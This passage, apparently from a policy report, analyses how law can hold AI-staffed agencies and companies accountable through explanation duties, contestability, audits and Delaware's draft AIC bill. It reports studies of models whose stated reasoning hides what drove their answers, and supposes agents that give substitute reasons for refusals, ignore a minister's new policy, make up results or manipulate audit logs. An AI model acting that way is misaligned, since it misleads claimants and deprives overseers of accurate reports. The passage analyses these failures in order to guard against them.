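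The case doesn't settle much, though. The majority accepted that their description of a decision might not apply to every legal issue. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that they took it from a refugee case in which a tribunal member had plainly made up his mind and the court only had to decide whether it was too late to change it. A legislature can also provide that a computer's output counts as the agency's decision, as Australia has for the registration of business names. One sentence in the benefits statute would do this for the example agency. *Deliberation and automation*, an article about the case, calls for a flexible, modern reading of "decision".

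### What European law requires an agency to explain

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too poor. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of its ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides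 how much she may see.

"Actually applied" is a stricter test than State Farm's. An American agency has to give a satisfactory explanation, and judges normally accept it as the agency's real reasoning. The European firm has to describe what its system did with this person's data, so a sensible explanation that described some other process would not comply.

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, and the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, other than those in critical infrastructure. Unlike the privacy rule, Article 86 also covers decisions that an official made herself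 on the basis of an AI system's output.

The right's starting date is harder to determine. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the law postponing the duties on human oversight did not change it. For listed uses such as benefits, the postponement to December 2027 covers only three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, according to the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter and was not amended, so on a literal reading it already applies. But the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so an agency could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027. Public authorities that use older systems have another argument, because a transitional rule gives them until 2 August 2030 to comply with the Act.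 Until a court rules on this, a claimant would be wiser to rely on the privacy law.

### The case that American law can accommodate automated agencies

The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr made the best-known case for automated government in "Regulating by Robot", a 2017 article. They argued that American agencies could let machine-learning systems decide individual cases, and even choose between rules, without major changes to the law.

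One obstacle is the principle that Congress may not give away its power without guidance on how to use it. Coglianese and Lehr replied that people have to specify an algorithm's goal mathematically, which often provides more guidance than an official receives. Another obstacle is due process. In a 1976 case about disability benefits, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the claimant's interest against the risk of error and the cost of further safeguards. An algorithm that makes fewer mistakes at a lower cost does well on that test. Coglianese and Lehr returned to the duty to give reasons in a 2019 article, "Transparency and Algorithmic Governance", where they argued that officials can meet it by explaining what goal they gave the system, what data it used and how they tested it. Courts already defer to agencies on technical matters and don't expect an account of every calculation.

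This is a convincing defense of the decision to use the agents. The director can show a court that she tested the agents first and that they wrongly refuse fewer people than the clerks did. State Farm requires that kind of explanation for a change of policy. It helps the man with the refusal letter much less. If the agency tells him that 95 percent of its refusals are correct, he still doesn't know what it thinks is wrong with his claim. Federal agencies must normally give a brief statement of grounds when they deny a written request, and an accuracy figure hardly counts as one.

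Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argued in "The Automated Administrative State" (2021) that legislatures give agencies power because they are expert and can adapt, and that an agency gives up this justification when it hands its work to software it doesn't understand. Katherine Strandburg argued in 2019 that explanations matter to the people who set an agency's criteria as well as to the people those criteria affect, since nobody can sensibly revise a rule without knowing how it works. Her point is more useful for human direction. Regardless of who reads the files, an agency that can bring in the carers when the legislature tells it to, and show that it has done so, has kept much of the justification that Calo and Citron fear losing.

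Coglianese and Lehr were also writing about systems that produced a score or a prediction, which an official still had to explain, whereas the agents write the explanation too.

### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

An official might need 20 minutes to write a careful refusal letter, but the agents can write all 2,000 of the day's letters in very little time. Each letter can cite the right section of the statute and refer to the claimant's medical evidence, but it may still not give the reason that produced the refusal. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives that reason.

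Researchers test a model's explanations by planting a cue and checking whether the explanations mention it. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In one version, the correct answer in every example was "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning that supported it. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that followed a planted cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

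Newer models that reason at length before they answer did better, but their explanations still usually left out something that had changed their answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a reader can't treat length as a sign of honesty.

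The failures are rarer without planted hints. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models paired questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A, and counted how often a model gave the same answer to both and justified it each time. The rate was 13 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. This method detects only contradictory reasons, so a model that always relied on the same bad ground would pass.

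More encouragingly, METR also reported in 2025 that when a hint was so complicated that a model had to work through it step by step, the steps nearly always appeared in its written reasoning. If this holds for benefits work, a written income calculation is fairly trustworthy, because the agent needs the steps to reach the answer. But an agent needs no such steps to respond to a crude cue like the length of a doctor's letter, so the cue's influence might not appear in the written reasoning.

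All these models are several generations old, so the percentages shouldn't be read as rates for current agents. The tests also examined reasoning that a model wrote before its answer, and a letter drafted after a refusal is further from whatever caused the refusal. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how a small Claude model added 36 and 59, and found that its later explanation didn't match its computation. One pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying the one.

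### Two letters to the same man

Suppose the agents have the habit of refusing claims with short medical letters, like the program that told wolves from huskies by the snow. A man with a slipped disc applies, and his doctor has written two lines, stating the diagnosis and that he can't work for a year. The agents refuse him. An accurate letter would read:

> We refused your claim because your doctor's letter is only two lines long. Our system treats short letters as a sign of a weak claim.

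The agents would be more likely to send a substitute:

> We refused your claim because the medical evidence does not show how your condition limits you. Your doctor does not state how long you can sit or stand, or how much you can lift.

A court would quickly set aside the refusal in the accurate letter, since the length of a letter has no rational connection to the condition of a man's back. It would probably uphold the refusal in the substitute letter, because what that letter says about the file is true, the missing facts are relevant, and the agency gave this ground at the time, as Chenery requires. The substitute's only false claim is that the missing facts were the reason for the refusal, and nothing in the file shows that this claim is false.

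The man's response may hide the problem further. He asks his doctor for details, the doctor writes a full page, and the agents approve the claim. Everyone concludes that the denial letter gave the real reason. But the doctor's new letter was longer as well as more informative, so the approval is equally consistent with the agents' bad habit of favoring longer letters.

Separating the two explanations requires changing one thing at a time. Suppose a court-appointed expert reruns 200 refusals that all give the substitute reason. She runs them first unchanged, then with the missing details added but the doctor's letter kept to two lines, and then with a paragraph of pleasantries and no details.

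| Change to the doctor's letter | Refusals that become approvals if the stated reason is real | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Very few | 4 of 200 |
| Details added, still two lines | Most | 10 of 200 |
| Pleasantries added, no details | Very few | 150 of 200 |

With results like these, the agency could not credibly claim that missing details had decided most of the 200 cases. The Court of Justice suggested giving people similar information, namely how different data would have changed the result. But the expert needs the same version of the agents that made the decisions, and she must already suspect that length affected them. A court with a single file and no access to the agents could detect only cruder failures, such as a reason that contradicts the evidence.

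Substitute reasons can also conceal a failure of human direction. When the minister decides that a part-time job no longer rules people out, the agents could keep refusing the 260 people with such jobs and give weak medical evidence as the reason instead. Anyone reading the letters would think the new policy had taken effect. The daily total of refusals would be better evidence than the letters, because it would still be near 2,000 when it should have fallen.

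The agency can make substitution harder by changing the order of work. The agents would first record a finding on each condition, such as illness or income, and an ordinary program would then refuse the claim only if a finding went against the claimant. The refusal letter would report that finding. This guarantees that the condition named in the letter produced the refusal, so the agents couldn't blame illness for a decision about a part-time job. It doesn't guarantee that they reached the finding properly, since they could still find a claimant "not too ill to work" because of the length of the doctor's letter.

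### Whether officials' reasons are any more faithful

Experiments support Vallor and Vierkant's point that people invent reasons too. In a study published in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and 12 percent the pair on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues had people choose the more attractive of two faces and then secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. In many of the other cases, they explained why they had preferred the face they had just rejected.

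Officials can also deliberately give a reason other than their real one. In 2018, the American commerce secretary announced that the census would ask about citizenship because the Justice Department needed the data to protect voting rights. The explanation was adequate on its own, and the Supreme Court thought the evidence could support his choice. But internal records showed that he had wanted the question from early on and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. In 2019, the Court concluded that the voting-rights explanation was contrived and sent the matter back.

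So human reasons aren't reliably more faithful, and a court that accepted clerks' letters has no principled ground for rejecting an agent's letter merely because the decision's real cause may differ from the stated one. The means of checking differ, however, since the secretary left emails and his staff could be questioned under oath. American judges rarely probe an official's thinking without strong evidence of bad faith. That restraint partly reflects respect for officials, and it makes little sense for software. Checking also matters more for agents, because a clerk's private prejudice affects only her own files, whereas a habit shared by 500 agents affects everyone's files.

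"Giving Reasons", a 1995 article by the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, suggests another use for reasons. Someone who gives a reason commits herself to a general rule, even if she decided for a different reason. If the agency tells a man that his claim failed for lack of detail about sitting and lifting, it should approve the next similar claimant who supplies that detail in two lines. An agency that had to honour these commitments would have to make its agents decide cases by the reasons they state in their letters, and each broken commitment would be evidence that the letters gave the wrong reasons.

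Courts would need to adapt their remedy as well. After the Chenery ruling in 1943, the Commission's staff had to reconsider their policy before they could write a better opinion. If a judge sends a refusal back to the example agency with an order to explain it properly, the agents can produce a better letter in seconds without reconsidering anything. The judge should instead order the agency to decide the claim again without the suspect ground and to show what changed.

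## Contestability for people affected by decisions

Contestability is the power of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed, usually within the organization that made it. A judge can also send a refusal back to the agency, but only if someone brings it to court, and most refused claimants never will. Contestability relies on the person who knows most about the case, so it works only if she has the time and confidence to object.

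### The steps of a challenge

Suppose a woman sends the example agency a medical letter in Polish, which states that she won't be able to work for at least a year. The agents read this as "less than a year" and refuse her claim because her illness won't last. A working system of contestation has six steps:

1. The agency tells her that it has refused her claim, that AI agents decided it and that she can challenge the decision.
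2. She can see the grounds for the refusal and the evidence behind them, including what the agents took her doctor's letter to mean.
3. She has a way to object that she can actually use, in a language she speaks.
4. Someone with the power to change the result looks at her claim again.
5. The agency pays her, including the money it owes for the weeks she waited.
6. The agency corrects whatever made the agents misread the letter.

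Some people never appeal the decisions that affect them. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a survey by Sarah Myers West in which 245 users of online platforms had chosen not to appeal. Some of them didn't know how, and others didn't expect a reply.

The second step requires evidence as well as a clear letter. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, distinguishes an explanation from the evidence someone needs to test it. The woman may understand that the agency thinks her illness will be short, but she can't show that this is wrong until she sees the mistranslation. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among the 120 that had ended, people who got at least partial access to the evidence won 101 of 109 cases, and people who got none won 1 of 11.

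The gap probably exaggerates what access achieves. Stewart coded the cases alone, and he warns that cases that reach a court are unusual. In borderline cases, he also counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so a strong case could look like a case with access. Evidence also isn't always enough to win. In six cases against online platforms, the plaintiffs had full access and still lost, because American law shields platforms from liability.

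Stewart proposes letting people rerun a decision with altered inputs. The woman could replace the Polish letter with an English translation and see the refusal change to an approval. Something similar happened at iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose hiring software rejected older applicants. According to the American employment commission's complaint, one rejected woman applied again with a later birth date and got an interview. The drawback is that someone not entitled to a benefit could also try different letters until one worked. Stewart would have licensed representatives run the tests where the risks are high.

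Rerunning a decision can also answer the wrong question. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, separate contestation from "recourse", which is advice on what to change so that the next application succeeds. Recourse assumes that the refusal was right. Telling the woman to submit a longer letter is recourse, but she was entitled to the money with the letter she had. Freiesleben and his co-authors argue that common explanation tools show at most that a system makes mistakes somewhere near a person's case. They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing the decision itself:

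- The system had a fact about her wrong, such as how long her illness will last.
- It left out a fact that would have overruled the rest, such as an operation she has next month.
- Other models with equally good support disagree about her, so the refusal depended on which one the agency happened to use.

### Building a challenge into the system

*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of submissions on Australia's AI ethics framework, found that a majority treated contestation as an appeal after the event. In *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), Marco Almada argued for starting earlier, through "contestability by design", which makes the means of challenge a requirement at every stage of a system's life. People who will depend on the agency could then object to its assumptions before it switches the agents on. A Polish speaker might have asked at that stage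 who had tested the agents on foreign letters.

Kars Alfrink and colleagues listed the features of a contestable system, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarizes: built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour, controls for correcting the system's decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let affected people and third parties examine the system. Their *Contestable AI by Design* also describes third parties using these tools to contest decisions on behalf of individuals and groups, which would help people too ill to appeal themselves.

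### What European law guarantees

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts when organizations, including private companies, may make decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organization may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person or if she has explicitly consented. Article 22(3) then entitles her, at a minimum, to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

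A benefits agency would more likely rely on another exception, for decisions that a statute authorizes. Article 22(3) doesn't apply directly to those decisions, but the statute must contain suitable safeguards, so the claimant's protection depends on how well the legislature wrote them.

Almada thought it unclear whether such rights cover only decisions with no human involvement or also decisions that software effectively shapes. The Court of Justice chose a fairly broad reading in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she could have been left without an explanation, because the bank couldn't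 explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to.

The ruling makes it harder for an AI-staffed organization to avoid Article 22 by buying its assessments from another firm. The case involved two companies, but the reasoning also suggests that Article 22 still covers refusals by an organization's own agents when an employee follows the agents almost every time.

Article 22(3) is very short, and sets no deadline, no test for a successful challenge and no duty to fix the underlying fault. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, provide a way to describe what it leaves open. They sort contestation procedures along two axes. A rule fixes the details in advance, whereas a standard grants the right and leaves the details to whoever applies it. A procedural right says how to object, and a substantive one also specifies the grounds on which an objection should succeed. In the benefits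 agency, the four types might look like this:

| | How to object | How to object, and on what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Claimants may appeal within 60 days, and a person must reply within 20. | The same, and the agency must pay anyone it refused because it misread a document. |
| Standard | Claimants may contest a refusal. | Claimants may contest a refusal that ignores relevant medical evidence. |

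Article 22(3) belongs in the bottom left. The American law on disputed credit card charges, another of Kaminski and Urban's case studies, is close to the top right. It lists the errors a customer may dispute, allows her 60 days to dispute them in writing, gives the bank at most 90 days to resolve the dispute, and stops the bank from collecting the disputed sum in the meantime.

Detailed rules on how to contest a refusal would protect claimants better than a general standard, which leaves an AI-staffed agency to decide what contesting involves, at least until a court intervenes. The grounds for contesting should stay broader, because AI agents can go wrong in ways that nobody listed in advance, and a claimant shouldn't lose because the error in her case isn't on the list.

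### Eight errors in a hundred

Even a fair and accurate appeal system corrects only the errors that people bring to it. Of the 100 people the agency wrongly refuses each day, suppose that 10 percent appeal and 80 percent of those win. Then

100 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 8

The agency corrects 8 of the 100 errors. Perfect reviewers would raise that to 10, while doubling the appeal rate would raise it to 16. The agency would therefore correct more errors by making appeals easier than by improving its reviewers.

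In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide public health cover for older and disabled Americans, and often require doctors to get approval before treatment. The most recent figures that include an appeal rate are for 2024 and come from KFF, a health policy research organization. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 percent. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the denials that were appealed. That makes about 380,000 reversals, or 9 percent of all denials.

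The 9 percent is close to the agency's eight in a hundred but measures something different. The agency's figure is a share of errors, whereas nobody knows how many of the 4.1 million denials were wrong. If the 3.6 million unchallenged denials had been appealed and overturned at the same rate as the others, about 2.9 million would have been reversed. The true number is probably lower, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and some requests succeed on appeal only because the doctor has added missing paperwork.

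KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 percent of standard requests and reversed 67 percent of the denials that people appealed. The earlier reversal rate of 80.7 percent came from a different group of insurers, so the rate may not have fallen. The insurers also didn't have to publish how many appeals they received, so the 67 percent rate doesn't show how many denials were corrected.

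The pattern is starkest for stays in skilled nursing facilities. Drawing on reports by a federal inspector general, KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) found that people appealed 18 percent of denials of these stays and won 95 percent of those appeals. KFF suggests that insurers may be routinely refusing care that people need. Alternatively, they may expect few appeals and approve the care when people do appeal, because losing before the independent reviewer at the next stage would hurt their public ratings.

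On either reading, wrongly refusing people can save money even if nearly every appeal succeeds, when few people appeal. An agency that wrongly refuses 100 people and pays the eight who win on appeal saves 92 payments. If a company rewards its agents for cutting costs, they could drift into refusing every doubtful customer and paying the few who complain, without anyone planning it.

One remedy is to make some reviews automatic. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer without the patient having to ask. Two other kinds of American health plan have no such automatic medical review, and in 2025 they reversed 47 and 43 percent of appealed denials, compared with 67 percent in Medicare Advantage. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers review cases more carefully the first time. The plans also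 serve different people, so the comparison is only suggestive. Automatic review still starts only after someone has made a first appeal.

### When a few appeals are enough

Defenders of contestability can reply that appeals do more than correct individual decisions. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that challenging one decision can uncover a systematic error. Appeals are better at uncovering such errors with AI agents than with clerks, because when one agent misreads a letter, that is evidence about every agent running on the same model.

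Suppose, as before, that 40 of the agency's 100 daily errors involve letters in a foreign language. These claimants probably find it harder to appeal, so suppose only one of the 40 does, along with nine of the other 60. The total is still ten appeals a day, but a fault that causes 40 percent of the errors now produces only 10 percent of the justified appeals, which makes it look minor. At a success rate of 80 percent, the agency will still reverse three such refusals in about four working days. If three reversals with the same cause had to trigger a search, staff could rerun recent claims with foreign-language letters, find the fault and prevent 40 wrong refusals a day, five times as many as individual appeals correct.

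For this to happen, reviewers have to record why each refusal was wrong. If the woman had attached a translation to her appeal, recording only "overturned on new evidence" would hide the misreading. The agency must also have a duty to correct the fault and reopen the earlier refusals without waiting for the people affected to appeal. Without such a duty, an organization can lose appeals and keep making the same error, as the Australian department did when it kept averaging incomes after tribunals had ruled against it.

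People can sometimes challenge a decision-making method directly in court. Bellovin's *Contestability* cites a case from Arkansas, which had begun using an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people received. Several people whose hours fell challenged the algorithm's use, arguing that the state hadn't given proper notice of the change. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court left in place a temporary order against using it. Winning appeals about their own hours would not have given them such an order.

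### Harms that nobody can appeal

The Arkansas claimants could go to court because the method had cut their own care. The right to bring a case, called standing, usually requires that the person suing has been harmed. Verfassungsblog's *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making* (2022) observes that court remedies generally concern individuals, not groups or society.

Some of the agency's failures injure nobody in particular. With its five checking agents, it wrongly refuses about 20 more people a day than the minister allows. Each of the 100 people wrongly refused can appeal against her own refusal, but none can show that she is one of the extra 20, and nobody can appeal against the total. If the agency's agents tell callers that carers needn't apply, carers who don't apply as a result have no refusal to contest. Under the minister's policy for doubtful claims, 130 people a day receive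 money they aren't entitled to. They won't complain, and the taxpayers who fund the payments don't know about the errors.

Kaminski and Malgieri, in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, propose a group right to contest AI systems. A carers' association could then challenge what the agents say on the phone without first finding a carer whom the agents had formally refused. The association would need data that no single member has, such as recordings of a week's calls, and somebody would have to decide which associations hold the right. A taxpayers' group could equally claim the right to challenge the 130 wrong payments, so a group right wouldn't always favour claimants.

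### AI reviewers and AI-written appeals

Appeals take longer to review than claims. If one in ten of the 2,000 claimants refused each day appeals, and each appeal takes half an hour, the agency's staff need 100 of their 140 hours a day to review them. An AI-staffed organization will want AI agents to do this work too.

An agent can be a good reviewer. It doesn't get tired, and the experiments on human oversight give little reason to think a hurried employee would do better. But if it runs on the same model as the agents that refused the claim, it may misread the Polish letter in the same way. The appeal would then confirm the mistake and make it look as if someone had checked it. Article 22(3) also requires human intervention where it applies. *The right to human decision* reports that governments with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed some form of review by people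 with final authority.

Claimants can use AI too. A language model can write an appeal in seconds, and some services already draft appeals against American insurers' denials. These services help people who would otherwise drop out because they can't write a formal letter or don't speak the language, but they could also overwhelm the reviewers. Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine, raised the concern that human review may be too much work for a team of people. If all 2,000 claimants refused each day appealed, the reviews would take 1,000 hours a day. The staff could hear 280 appeals a day if they did nothing else, so 34,400 would be waiting after 20 working days.

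Fees or strict limits would reduce the number of appeals, but they would mostly deter claimants who are poor or ill. Sorting the appeals is better. Suppose the agency runs all 2,000 through a model from another developer, which flags 200 of the refusals as wrong, including 70 of the 100 that are. Staff hear those 200 appeals in 100 hours. At the same 80 percent success rate, they correct 56 errors, seven times as many as when one in ten people appealed. The other 30 wrongly refused people are worse off, because two models have now decided against them and no person has looked at their files. They would need a second chance to ask for a human reviewer, and some people the agency had rightly refused would ask too.

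The agency could do this without appeals by running the second model on every refusal before sending the letter. An appeal can still add facts that aren't in the file. If the claimant has an operation next month, for example, neither model can account for it unless she mentions it. This is a good reason to ask her first what information was missing, and then whether the agency misread anything in the file.

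### A veto over errors

A successful appeal makes the agency apply its own rules properly. Freiesleben and colleagues restrict their theory to this kind of challenge, which holds an organization to principles it already accepts. They set aside whether those principles are right. At the benefits agency, the woman can use her appeal to prove that her illness will last a year, but not to argue that six months should be enough.

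Contestability gives affected people a veto over errors in their own cases, though a weak one while 92 of 100 errors go uncorrected, and no share in setting the organization's direction. Almada's early objections and Kaminski and Malgieri's group right come closer, because they let people dispute the criteria. But the minister can listen to a carers' association and still keep her policy. That is mostly right in a democracy, since other people also have a stake in the scheme and claimants can vote. Customers of a private AI-staffed company have no vote in it, and if they dislike its purpose, they can usually only take their business elsewhere.

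Appeals can still help the people who do direct an organization. When the minister decides that a part-time job no longer rules anyone out, agents that ignore her will go on refusing 260 people a day for that reason. If a tenth of those people appeal, the agency will receive 26 appeals a day showing that it isn't following its new policy. But if she tightens the scheme instead and the agents go on approving 260 people a day whom she meant to exclude, none of them will appeal. The director's daily sample won't find them either, because it contains only refusals.

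## Liability, capital, records and regulators

An outside auditor could find the 260 people whom the agents keep paying against the minister's wishes, because an auditor can examine approvals as well as refusals and doesn't have to wait for a complaint. Institutional accountability is an organization's duty to explain and justify its conduct to an outside body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. This definition follows a 2007 article by the political scientist Mark Bovens, which describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and the forum it answers to.

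*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a record of who decided what provides only answerability, and that accountability also requires that the explanation can have consequences, such as a correction or a penalty.

Bovens also asked who should answer to the forum when many people contributed to a decision. The organization can answer as a single body, the person at the top can answer for everyone, every member can answer for the whole, or each member can answer for their own part. An AI-staffed organization has few people who could answer, so it is tempting to let the organization answer instead.

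### A company with an agent as its manager

Delaware, the legal home of more than two million companies, is considering a version of that approach. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. On 30 October, Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reported that the draft had not gone to the governor or the legislature because the state's AI Commission still had questions. A month later, Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) said the bill was awaiting the legislature's return in January 2027.

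Each AIC would have a single member, roughly its owner, who supplies its capital. Its manager must be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that pursues "specific, predetermined goals without routine human supervision or intervention". The manager runs the business, follows the company's operating agreement and keeps a signed record of every action it takes. If the company loses its manager, the member must appoint another agent within 30 days and run the business herself in the meantime. The company may have any lawful purpose except banking.

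At first, AICs could exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a committee may exempt participants from particular state rules. The agency that enforces a rule can veto an exemption from it. The sandbox lasts 30 months, and each test within it could last up to 24 months.

Under the draft, an individual who wanted to own an AIC would have to set up an ordinary company first. Only an approved applicant can form an AIC in the sandbox, only an entity can apply, and the definition of "entity" excludes individuals. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that the member can be a person or an entity. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that builds law into AI systems. The draft's chapter on AICs does allow an individual to be a member, but that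 chapter is subject to the sandbox's rules. The wording about individuals would matter if Delaware later moved the form out of the sandbox and into its general law, which Spotlight Delaware reports Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to do.

Individuals can't be counterparties either, so an AIC in the sandbox couldn't sell coffee to the customers of Mona's café. But it could work for a government agency, which counts as an entity. If the example agency hired an AIC to decide its claims, the agency would be the counterparty and the 10,000 claimants a day would be outsiders, even though the AIC's decisions would affect their lives.

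### What outsiders can see and do

Before dealing with a counterparty, an AIC must disclose who is behind it, when the test will end, that the state doesn't endorse the test and that the participant has liability protections. It must also explain how to complain to the official in charge of the sandbox or to the Attorney General. The draft doesn't require the AIC to give the claimants the same notice.

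| Forum | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Administrator (the Secretary of State or her designee) | Records of the test, on request | Suspend the test immediately and order the company dissolved |
| Sandbox Committee | The application and any reports it requires | Admit or reject applicants, set conditions, revoke admission |
| Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court | Evidence in the cases before it | Decide disputes with counterparties, dissolve the company for cause |
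| General Assembly | The committee's reports | Change, end or extend the scheme |

On paper, these arrangements satisfy Bovens's definition. The Administrator can act before any harm occurs if she has reasonable grounds to believe that a participant is about to break the law or act outside its approved purpose. But she will have difficulty detecting such cases. If an AIC decided the example agency's claims for two years, at 220 working days a year, it would leave records of 4.4 million decisions, and the draft doesn't require anyone to read a sample of them.

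State Representative Krista Griffith, a member of the subcommittee that produced the draft, told Delaware Public Media that an attorney would review the logs. Fasken describes limits encoded in the agent, which the agent would have to check before each action. The June text requires neither the attorney's review nor the encoded limits, though a later version or the committee's own rules might.

The manager also writes the log. Ash, HurumoAI's technology officer, could easily have signed a record of the 40 percent improvement it had made up. Critics cited by Fasken point to recent reports of agents manipulating audit logs, and ask how anyone can verify compliance if the agent can influence the evidence. Comparing the log with records the agent can't edit, such as its bank's, would partly address this. The draft also requires the manager to record what it did but not why, so an accurate log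 may not explain a refusal.

Applicants must swear that they have the technical and operational ability to terminate their agent. Rosenbacke and colleagues would call this "a claim, not a fact" until someone had used or tested that power. They want tests under independent observation, which the draft doesn't require. An off switch also helps only if someone knows when to use it. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's engineers had seen some of the agents' unauthorized traffic in May, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, they didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

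The forum itself answers to very few people. The draft exempts the committee's decisions from judicial review under the state's Administrative Procedures Act and makes its decisions on admission and revocation final. If the Secretary of State suspends a company, it can appeal only to a committee that she chairs, and she or the governor can remove six of the ten voting members at will. Limiting review saves time, which matters because a long court battle could leave a dangerous agent running. But it also protects lax decisions, since a claimant who thought the committee should never have admitted the company couldn't use the act to challenge the admission. The committee must keep participants' records confidential, and the only public report it must publish can come as late as six months after the last test ends.

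### Who pays for harm

Many legal wrongs depend on what someone knew or intended, which is hard to establish when the wrongdoer is a language model. Under the draft, a court would therefore presume that the agent and the company know whatever the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. The court would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

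Suppose an AIC tells a buyer that a used machine has never needed repair, though the repair bill is in the agent's files. The buyer doesn't have to prove what happened inside the model. This sensibly addresses one part of the responsibility gap, because the buyer can recover money without finding a guilty person. The scope of the presumptions is unclear, though, since a model trained on much of the internet could derive very many facts. They also don't extend to the member.

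The member isn't liable for the company's debts merely because she owns it, but her protection has several limits:

- She is liable if she used the company for fraud or a "willful" violation of law, which includes conduct that she should have known was illegal.
- She is liable if she let it do business that she knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose.
- She remains liable under other law for her own conduct, such as carelessly setting up the agent.
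- If the company lacked adequate capital when it caused the harm, she loses a defence against claims that it was merely her instrument or her agent.

To be adequately capitalized, an AIC must have enough capital for its line of business, and its assets must exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount. The draft leaves the Secretary of State to set that amount. The member can withdraw profits as long as the AIC stays adequately capitalized, so even a very profitable AIC needn't build up large reserves.

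Two provisions of the draft conflict when a company causes more harm than it can pay for. Suppose the minimum capital is $1 million, and an AIC with slightly more than that does $10 million of damage. Under the liability rule, the member doesn't owe the remaining $9 million or so. But the draft also requires her to add money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and lets creditors enforce this duty. Read literally, the duty would make her pay in about $10 million, with $9 million going to the unpaid damages and $1 million restoring the minimum. A court might restrict the duty to ordinary business losses, because otherwise limited liability would be nearly worthless. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the corporate law scholar Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would give its owner the intended protection, and this conflict is a good reason to share her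 doubt.

### The judgment-proof problem

If the protection does hold, it weakens the owner's reason to prevent harm. The economist Steven Shavell showed in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986) that judgment-proof injurers, those that can't pay the damages they owe, tend to take too little care.

Suppose an AIC has $1 million of capital and a 2 percent chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. The expected yearly losses are

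Society: 0.02 × $10 million = $200,000

Owner: 0.02 × $1 million = $20,000

A precaution that costs $100,000 a year would remove the risk. Society would gain $100,000 a year on balance, but the owner would be $80,000 worse off, so she doesn't buy it. Even if a court later found the company negligent for leaving it out, the company would still pay only $1 million.

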